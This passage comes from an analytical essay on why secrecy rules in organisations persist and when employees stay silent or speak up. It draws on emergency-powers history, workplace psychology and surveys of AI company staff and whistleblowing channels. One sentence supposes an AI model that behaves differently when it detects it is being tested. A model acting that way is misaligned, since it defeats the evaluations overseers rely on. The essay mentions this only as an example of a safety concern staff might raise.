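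In a growing organisation, many people may never learn why a rule exists. The Bolsheviks had about 730,000 members in March 1921 and recruited heavily after Lenin's death. Trotsky complained that the recruits had no experience of the party's earlier arguments and were used to obeying authority. If this explanation is right, rules will last longest where staff turn over quickly, and few people will be able to say what an old rule was for. But in the first of the light experiments, replacing people gradually eroded the norm. Newcomers preserve a rule when they can't easily see what would happen without it. Unlike most rules, secrecy rules hide much of the evidence that would show whether they are needed.

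Finally, a rule may last because repealing it is nobody's job. Unlike the first explanation, this one predicts that hardly anyone will defend the rule and that it will collapse soon after people notice it. OpenAI's threat to vested equity and Google's lifetime ban on criticism both fit, since each company retreated within days of critical press coverage. If managers had valued these clauses highly, they would presumably have fought harder for them. But bad publicity also makes a rule harder to defend, so a fast retreat doesn't prove that the company had merely neglected it.

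### The ratchet in emergency government

The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the best-known theory of how emergency powers accumulate. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US government expands in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. He called this a ratchet. Officials and interest groups acquire a stake in the new powers, courts approve them, and the public gets used to a government that does more.

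Higgs cared more about the government's authority than about its spending, because a power can remain in law unused and cost nothing. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control commerce with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, during peacetime, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved his action three days later.

One objection to Higgs's argument that crises enlarge governments is that governments also grow without them. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built a larger welfare state than the United States, so wealth, ageing populations and voters' wishes must explain much of the growth. Higgs did not claim that crises explain all of it, but these other causes make it hard to tell how much a given crisis added.

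Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, challenged the idea of a ratchet more directly in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which was about civil liberties after the attacks of September 2001. They argued that people who believe in a ratchet rarely explain why temporary restrictions should become permanent, and that the American government has usually relaxed wartime restrictions once the danger passed. If every crisis had permanently removed some freedom, Americans would have far less of it now than in 1800.

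Two American laws from the First World War support a weaker version of the ratchet, in which restrictions on disclosing secrets tend to survive and restrictions on opinions are easier to remove. The Espionage Act of 1917 punished people who disclosed defence information, and the Sedition Act of 1918 punished "disloyal" language about the government. Congress repealed the Sedition Act in December 1920 but kept the Espionage Act, which prosecutors still use against officials who leak to the press. The ban on insulting the government had many critics, who could argue that it had no use in peacetime, while the Espionage Act still had a plausible purpose.

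### What sunset clauses do

A sunset clause should work best on rules that persist through neglect, because they end if no one acts. It should be less effective when people who benefit from a rule can vote to renew it.

Britain mostly renewed its temporary terrorism laws rather than letting them lapse. In November 1974, after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in about two days. The act would lapse after six months unless renewed, but Parliament renewed or re-enacted it for more than 25 years and then replaced it with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act 2000. The repeated renewals did lead to several official reviews, and in 1998 the government let lapse one of the harshest powers, which allowed ministers to ban a person from part of the United Kingdom.

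Renewal can become almost automatic when one person controls it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and his successors kept extending it for more than four decades. The act also required Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but neither chamber voted on ending one until 2019. Agencies have also kept thousands of patent secrecy orders in force by renewing them every year.

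The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 2001, had a more mixed result. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made fourteen permanent in 2006. One of the other two expanded investigators' power to demand business records, and Congress renewed it several times. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government had been using this power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress banned that bulk collection in 2015, when the power next came up for renewal, and let the expanded power lapse in 2020.

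The deadline gave legislators a chance to change the law, but they used it properly only after a leak revealed to the public what they were renewing. Secrecy rules are especially prone to this problem because the people deciding on renewal may not know what the rule has hidden.

Canada's parliament let two emergency powers expire. For five years, its 2001 anti-terrorism law allowed compulsory questioning before a judge and arrest to prevent an attack. The police had barely used either power, and in 2007 the opposition parties voted down the minority government's attempt to extend them. Parliament brought them back in 2013 with another sunset clause. That Canada could restore the powers after they lapsed weakens the argument that a government must keep every emergency rule in case it needs it again.

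The American emergencies suggest that if an AI company put end dates on its own restrictions, it would matter a great deal who decided on renewal. If the manager who runs a project can extend its restrictions by ticking a box, they will probably last as long as he finds them convenient. A board committee that had to explain each renewal to staff in writing would at least need to come up with a reason. Fixed end dates don't suit every restriction, since stolen weights or an unrepaired flaw may be as dangerous after three years as after one.

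## What research finds about secrecy, loyalty and silence at work

An end date on a rule gives people an occasion to object, but someone still has to speak up. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied when workers do so, mostly in places unlike an AI company, such as a navy school, NASA and ordinary American firms. Very little research covers AI company staff directly, so conclusions about them depend heavily on how well the other findings carry over.

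### Threat and who gets heard

The best-known claim about organisations in a crisis is the threat-rigidity thesis. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that people who feel threatened take in less information and fall back on what has worked before, and that in organisations power also moves up to fewer people. They collected no new data but combined older studies of stressed individuals, close-knit groups and firms in trouble. They acknowledged that the researchers behind these studies did not all mean the same thing by "threat".

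Staw and colleagues predicted that a group would unite behind its leaders and put pressure on dissenters if it blamed an outside enemy and expected to win. If it blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted weaker leaders and more open dissent, but people who cite the thesis often leave this half out. An AI company racing a rival it hopes to beat fits the first case. OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 is harder to place, because the threat came from the company's own board and nearly all the staff supported the chief executive it had dismissed. Staw and colleagues also thought that a familiar response may be the right one when conditions change slowly, but that it becomes dangerous when old lessons no longer apply.

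In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested part of the thesis on 78 men at a US Navy technical school. Each student worked with a partner whom he saw only on video. The experimenters introduced the partner as either a lieutenant or a seaman, which made the student the junior or the senior member of the pair. The two had to judge which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Neither answer was correct, and the experimenters made the partner disagree most of the time. To create stress, they told some students that tear gas would enter the room (none did) and that only the student's own final score would count for the team.

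Junior students adopted their partner's answer in 43% of disagreements without stress and 59% with it. For senior students, the figure rose from 27% to about 40%. The seniors' result contradicts the thesis, which implies that people in charge listen less under threat. But they had nothing to lose by listening, since the seaman was only offering an opinion about a pattern, not telling them to cancel a launch. The juniors' result is less reassuring, because people who defer more may also speak up less. Driskell and Salas cite a flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the approach to landing. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

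In *Creativity During Threat to Organizational Survival*, Halinski, Boekhorst and colleagues (2023) studied a situation closer to that of an AI company, using data on 186 employees of an organisation that had cut many jobs after a major product failed. Managers gave better performance ratings to people who suggested small improvements and worse ones to people with radical ideas, and the ratings were related to who survived the cuts. Everyone there faced the same threat, so the data could not show that the threat had caused the pattern. To test this, the researchers ran two experiments, with 410 and 565 participants. In one, the threat was a competitor's successful innovation. Managers again gave lower ratings to employees with radical ideas. A radical idea isn't the same as dissent, but a manager trying to catch a rival would probably see a proposal to stop a training run as fairly radical.

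DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed four decades of work on the thesis that threats produce rigidity and found that researchers often use it without keeping to its assumptions. They asked for clearer answers about which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, had already objected to treating rigid responses as inevitable. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* offers some evidence that threats have the effects earlier work predicted, while opportunities do not.

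The AI race is both. The leading companies have been growing very fast and do not face the shortage of money that makes most threatened firms cut back. The thesis probably describes how they work in the weeks after a shock, such as a theft or a rival's surprise release, better than it describes how they work all year.

### Insiders, outsiders and structural secrecy

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in a 1906 essay that a secret changes relations between people whatever its content. The people who share it depend on one another's discretion and feel set apart from everyone else, while outsiders tend to assume that anything so carefully hidden must be important.

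Costas and Grey (2014) applied this idea to the workplace. They separate formal secrecy, which rests on rules and contracts, from informal secrecy, such as confidential gossip. They argue that both kinds create in-groups and out-groups, and so affect people's identity and power at work. Their book *Secrecy at Work* compares formal secrecy to walls and corridors, because the rules block information in some directions and channel it in others. They also argue that these rules don't follow clear principles or practical need. Both works illustrate theory with cases, and neither measures how much a given rule changes behaviour.

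The theory suggests that OpenAI's project tents can hinder criticism for reasons unrelated to contracts. An engineer who gets clearance joins a small circle of colleagues who trust her, and she may feel she is letting them down if she criticises the project to people outside the tent. Anyone inside the tent can also tell an outside critic that he hasn't seen the results.

Information can also disappear without anyone hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed in the cold. From NASA's documents and the official investigators' interviews, Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people believed they had knowingly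 broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights and each time found technical grounds for accepting it. Their reports got shorter as they went up through the launch reviews, so senior officials received the conclusion that the risk was acceptable without most of the reasons for doubting it.

The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA in a conference call not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their evidence. The Thiokol group in Utah went off the line to talk, and its managers overruled the engineers. When the call resumed, a NASA official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and the engineers said nothing. The listeners in Alabama and Florida could not see their faces, and some did not know the engineers still objected.

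No confidentiality agreement kept the engineers quiet, so scrapping such agreements would not have helped. An AI company's board could lose information in much the same way if it reads a one-page launch summary that lists red-teaming as complete but omits that the testers thought they had too little time. AI companies have fewer layers than NASA and its contractors, and staff can often post a worry where senior people will see it, but tents add new barriers to sharing information. Vaughan also studied only one case, and she knew how it ended. Reports lose detail on their way up before successful launches too, and her study can't show how often the loss leads to disaster.

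### Loyalty and the cost of leaving

Albert Hirschman wrote *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) after trying to explain why service on the Nigerian railways stayed poor even though customers could send goods by lorry. He concluded that competition had made the service worse. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and public funding let it survive without them. Workers face a similar choice between leaving (exit) and objecting (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives objections time to work, but managers take an objection more seriously when they believe the person might leave.

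In an invented example, a researcher at an AI company has $2.4 million in equity that will vest evenly over the next two years. She wants to oppose a launch and thinks there is a 10% chance that doing so will get her dismissed. For simplicity, her salary would be the same anywhere.

| Her outside offer | Cost of leaving now | Expected cost of objecting |
|---|---|---|
| No equity | $2.4 million | $240,000 |
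| $1.5 million in a rival's equity | $900,000 | $90,000 |
| $2.4 million in a rival's equity | Nothing | Nothing |

The rival's offer gives her less to lose by objecting, because she has somewhere to go if she loses her job, but it also makes leaving quietly more attractive. With a full match, she can choose between an argument she may lose and a pleasant new job. In Hirschman's account, loyalty would make her try the argument first. Without an offer, she has less to lose as her equity vests. After 18 months only $600,000 remains unvested, so the same 10% risk means an expected loss of $60,000. If the company grants her more equity in the meantime, the expected loss rises again.

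The table assumes that the rival would still want her after a public quarrel and that she can legally take the job. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026), a law review note, argues that broad confidentiality agreements can restrict where people work as much as non-competes do. A competitor's lawyers may be nervous about hiring a researcher whose contract covers nearly everything she knows.

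Hirschman also described a trap for people in organisations that can do great harm. They stay because they think things would get worse without them, and the greater the danger, the stronger this reason seems. He was thinking of officials in President Johnson's government who privately opposed the Vietnam War and did not resign. A safety researcher at an AI company could reason the same way for years. She might be right, since her replacement might care less about safety.

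Loyalty can also prompt people to speak. The psychologist Dominic Packer proposed in 2008 that members who identify strongly with a group usually conform but will dissent if they think the group is harming itself, while weakly attached members are more likely to keep quiet or drift away. He and Alison Chasteen tested this on university students in *Loyal Deviance* (2010). Students who identified strongly with their group were more willing to dissent from one of its norms when they thought about how the norm harmed the group than when they thought about how it harmed individuals. The students only said they were willing to dissent, and they had little to fear from speaking.

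Packer's theory suggests that dissent among an AI company's committed staff depends on what they count as harm to the group. If they believe the company exists to make AI safe for everyone, a reckless launch goes against its purpose, and the theory predicts that the most devoted people will object. If they believe the company has to stay ahead to do any good, as Jacob Coxon said people at Anthropic did, delaying the launch looks like the greater harm.

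*The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness-Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), by Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young, reports five studies of how fairness and loyalty affect whistleblowing. In the first, people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty said they were more willing to report wrongdoing. In two others, participants prompted to think about the importance of fairness were more willing to report than those prompted to think about the importance of loyalty. When asked about real decisions, people who had reported something tended to recall being moved by fairness, while those who had not tended to recall loyalty. Finally, when workers in an online marketplace could report another worker's poor work, those prompted to think about fairness were more likely to do so.

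Reporting a stranger's sloppy work for a small payment is very different from reporting friends and losing a career. The same three psychologists later found a similar pattern in survey answers from US federal employees. This supports the finding, though employees who have already blown the whistle may describe their values to fit what they did. At AI companies, it is also unclear whether loyalty favours silence or speaking up. A researcher may owe something to her team, her employer, its stated mission and the public, and an appeal to loyalty will push her towards silence only if she thinks first of her team or employer.

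### Why people keep quiet

Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They most often feared being seen as troublemakers or damaging a relationship. Many also thought that speaking up would change nothing, and fewer mentioned outright punishment. The sample is too small to estimate how common silence is, but the employees' reasons matter for AI companies because a law against retaliation does not address most of them.

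In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people also follow rules nobody has given them. They interviewed nearly 200 people at a large high-technology company, then tested what they had heard by surveying other workers. Many people assumed that a boss would take criticism of a project personally, and that they needed solid data or a solution before raising a problem. They also believed that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up would hurt their careers. These beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other explanations, such as how the person's current boss behaved. Like the estimates in the moving-light experiments, such a belief can outlast the person who prompted it, so employees may stay silent even when their manager welcomes criticism.

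The belief that employees need solid data before speaking up could do particular damage in AI safety. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may need another team's results to prove it. If she waits for proof, the model may already have launched. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him after he wrote to the board. For anyone who heard of it, the warning he describes would confirm the belief that employees shouldn't go over the boss's head.

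Surveys of workers in general give more positive results. The employment law firm Outten & Golden (2026) found that 73% of American workers felt comfortable voicing concerns or dissent without fear of retaliation, 10% did not, and 17% could not say. This finding and that of Milliken and colleagues can both be true, since someone can generally feel comfortable speaking up and still have once held back over something important. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, who are more comparable to AI staff. Among the 123 who reported ethical issues in their software, 61% felt that others valued their opinions on such issues. About a quarter rarely or never felt able to intervene.

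The best evidence about contracts comes from California, New Jersey and Illinois, which passed laws that stopped employers from using confidentiality agreements to hide illegal conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) used these laws to study what workers had been holding back. They examined millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, and checked whether the effects were larger in industries that used the agreements more.

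After the laws, employers' average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%. Reviewers wrote about 8% more about their employers' drawbacks and no more about the advantages. They also gave more advice to management and concealed less about their identities. In a 2022 version of the paper, Sockin and colleagues reported that work-related complaints to federal agencies had also risen, which suggests that people were not only complaining online.

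This study is strong because it records what people did, while most of the others record what people say they would do. It also shows that contracts had been holding back even people who could post anonymously. The harassment figure is harder to interpret because the #MeToo movement was encouraging people to talk about harassment at about the same time. Comparing industries that relied on these agreements to different degrees removes some of that problem. The laws freed people to talk about illegal conduct, so the study's findings may apply less to an employee who fears a lawful launch.

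*Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that after states weakened non-disclosure agreements, news about the affected firms increased and became more negative, especially on legal issues and social responsibility. Share prices also reacted more strongly to the articles. The increase in news was concentrated among firms with many employees and a lot of media attention. AI companies get a lot of media attention, but most have far fewer employees than a large retailer or bank, so a similar law might produce fewer stories about them.

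Changing a contract or a law doesn't remove fear. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes official channels for dissent at the US State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. Most agencies with such channels formally ban retaliation, but fear of it has often deterred people from using them. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers in 15 industries and concludes that programmes will work better if they pay people, protect them and let them report anonymously. That is plausible, but all 30 people spoke up, and colleagues who saw the same things and kept quiet might have needed something else.

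### What a group loses when nobody disagrees

Silence matters to a company as well as to the silent employee, because people who agree with each other may never find out what they collectively know. Suppose three managers are deciding whether to launch a model. All three know the same three reasons to launch, and each knows two reasons to wait that the others don't. Each manager favours launching, because each knows more reasons to launch than to wait. Together they have three reasons to launch and six to wait, but since they already agree, they may see no need to discuss their reasons.

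Psychologists call a group decision a hidden profile when no member can identify the best option from their own information. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose the best of four job candidates under this condition. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began by disagreeing did significantly better, partly because they discussed the information more thoroughly. This held even when every member's first choice was wrong.

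A dissenter can therefore help a group even when she is wrong. Managers often dismiss a worried researcher because she lacks the full picture, but her objection could still lead them to discover that they lack it too. In an earlier experiment, in 2002, Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues found that real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate, someone told to argue the other side, at getting groups to look for information against their preferred option. A company that silences real critics can't easily replace them by assigning someone to disagree.

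In these experiments, everyone was free to share what they knew, and nobody's salary depended on the answer. Compartments make the problem harder, because two of the three managers in the example might not have clearance to hear the third one's reasons. Gross found that wartime secrecy delayed follow-up inventions, which suggests a similar problem on a much larger scale.

Groupthink is a more famous but less well-supported explanation for bad group decisions. The psychologist Irving Janis argued in 1972 that close-knit groups under pressure suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. He drew on American policy failures such as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. A 1984 laboratory test, *Groupthink*, varied the cohesion of groups and the quality of their decision procedures. Groups of intermediate cohesion made the best decisions, and very cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended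 to make the worst. This roughly fits Janis's theory, but the researchers got this result only after redefining which groups counted as cohesive, and they called their support mixed.

Much of the other evidence comes from case studies by people who already knew that the decision had failed. Some of those cases don't fit the theory well either. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, James Esser's 1998 review of the research, includes an analysis of Watergate in which President Nixon's circle had little team spirit, but loyalty to Nixon and the wish to stay in the group held it together. Esser and a colleague had also coded 88 statements from the official report on the Challenger accident. They found pressure on dissenters but little sign that the people involved were especially close. Staw and colleagues had noted in 1981 that all of Janis's cases involved an outside threat, and suggested that the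 threat might matter more than cohesion.

An AI company has better reason to worry about a team that depends heavily on one leader's favour, or one that believes it is about to lose a race, than about a friendly team. This research does not show that a friendly team will decide badly.

### Evidence from AI companies

Rich staff have less reason than most workers to fear unemployment, but the fears of losing friends and reputation that Milliken and colleagues recorded probably apply to them almost unchanged. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that a launch or a rise in the company's value can act as a collective reward, which may lead staff to censor themselves with outside reviewers. It also warns that people with confidentiality agreements may fear breaching them, and recommends that managers explain exactly what staff may tell a reviewer.

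If only six people ran a test, an anonymous report about it leaves only six suspects. Leaks from OpenAI's tents narrow the suspects in the same way. The findings on anonymous reviews and hotlines therefore apply poorly to small specialist teams, even in companies that now employ thousands.

Some direct evidence on shared belief comes from *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which draws on interviews with people at leading AI companies and in universities. All the company participants reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, while the academics described their surroundings as sceptical. Company participants also said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join AI companies. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

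If believers are more likely to join AI companies, the staff may resemble Schulz-Hardt's unanimous groups on the question of whether to build dangerous AI at all. However, the interviews covered what people believed about AI and did not test whether anyone was afraid to disagree.

*Call on AI Companies*, part of AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, comes closer to answering that question. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggested that many staff did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected a report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is close to what Milliken and colleagues heard two decades earlier. But AIWI campaigns for whistleblowers and chose these quotations, and insiders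 who distrust their employers may have been more willing to talk to it.

Scores based on company documents are no substitute for asking staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for its speak-up culture, because the framework mentions the Raising Concerns Policy but does not itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. Employees may speak freely despite a poor document, or keep quiet despite an excellent one, depending on whether they saw a colleague who objected get promoted or disappear from the company.

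AIWI has also been running an anonymous survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them and how their companies evaluate what they report. AIWI has promised a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. That should make people more willing to answer, but the survey won't show whether staff at one company feel freer to object than staff at another. The invitation advises anyone on a work device to switch to another before starting.
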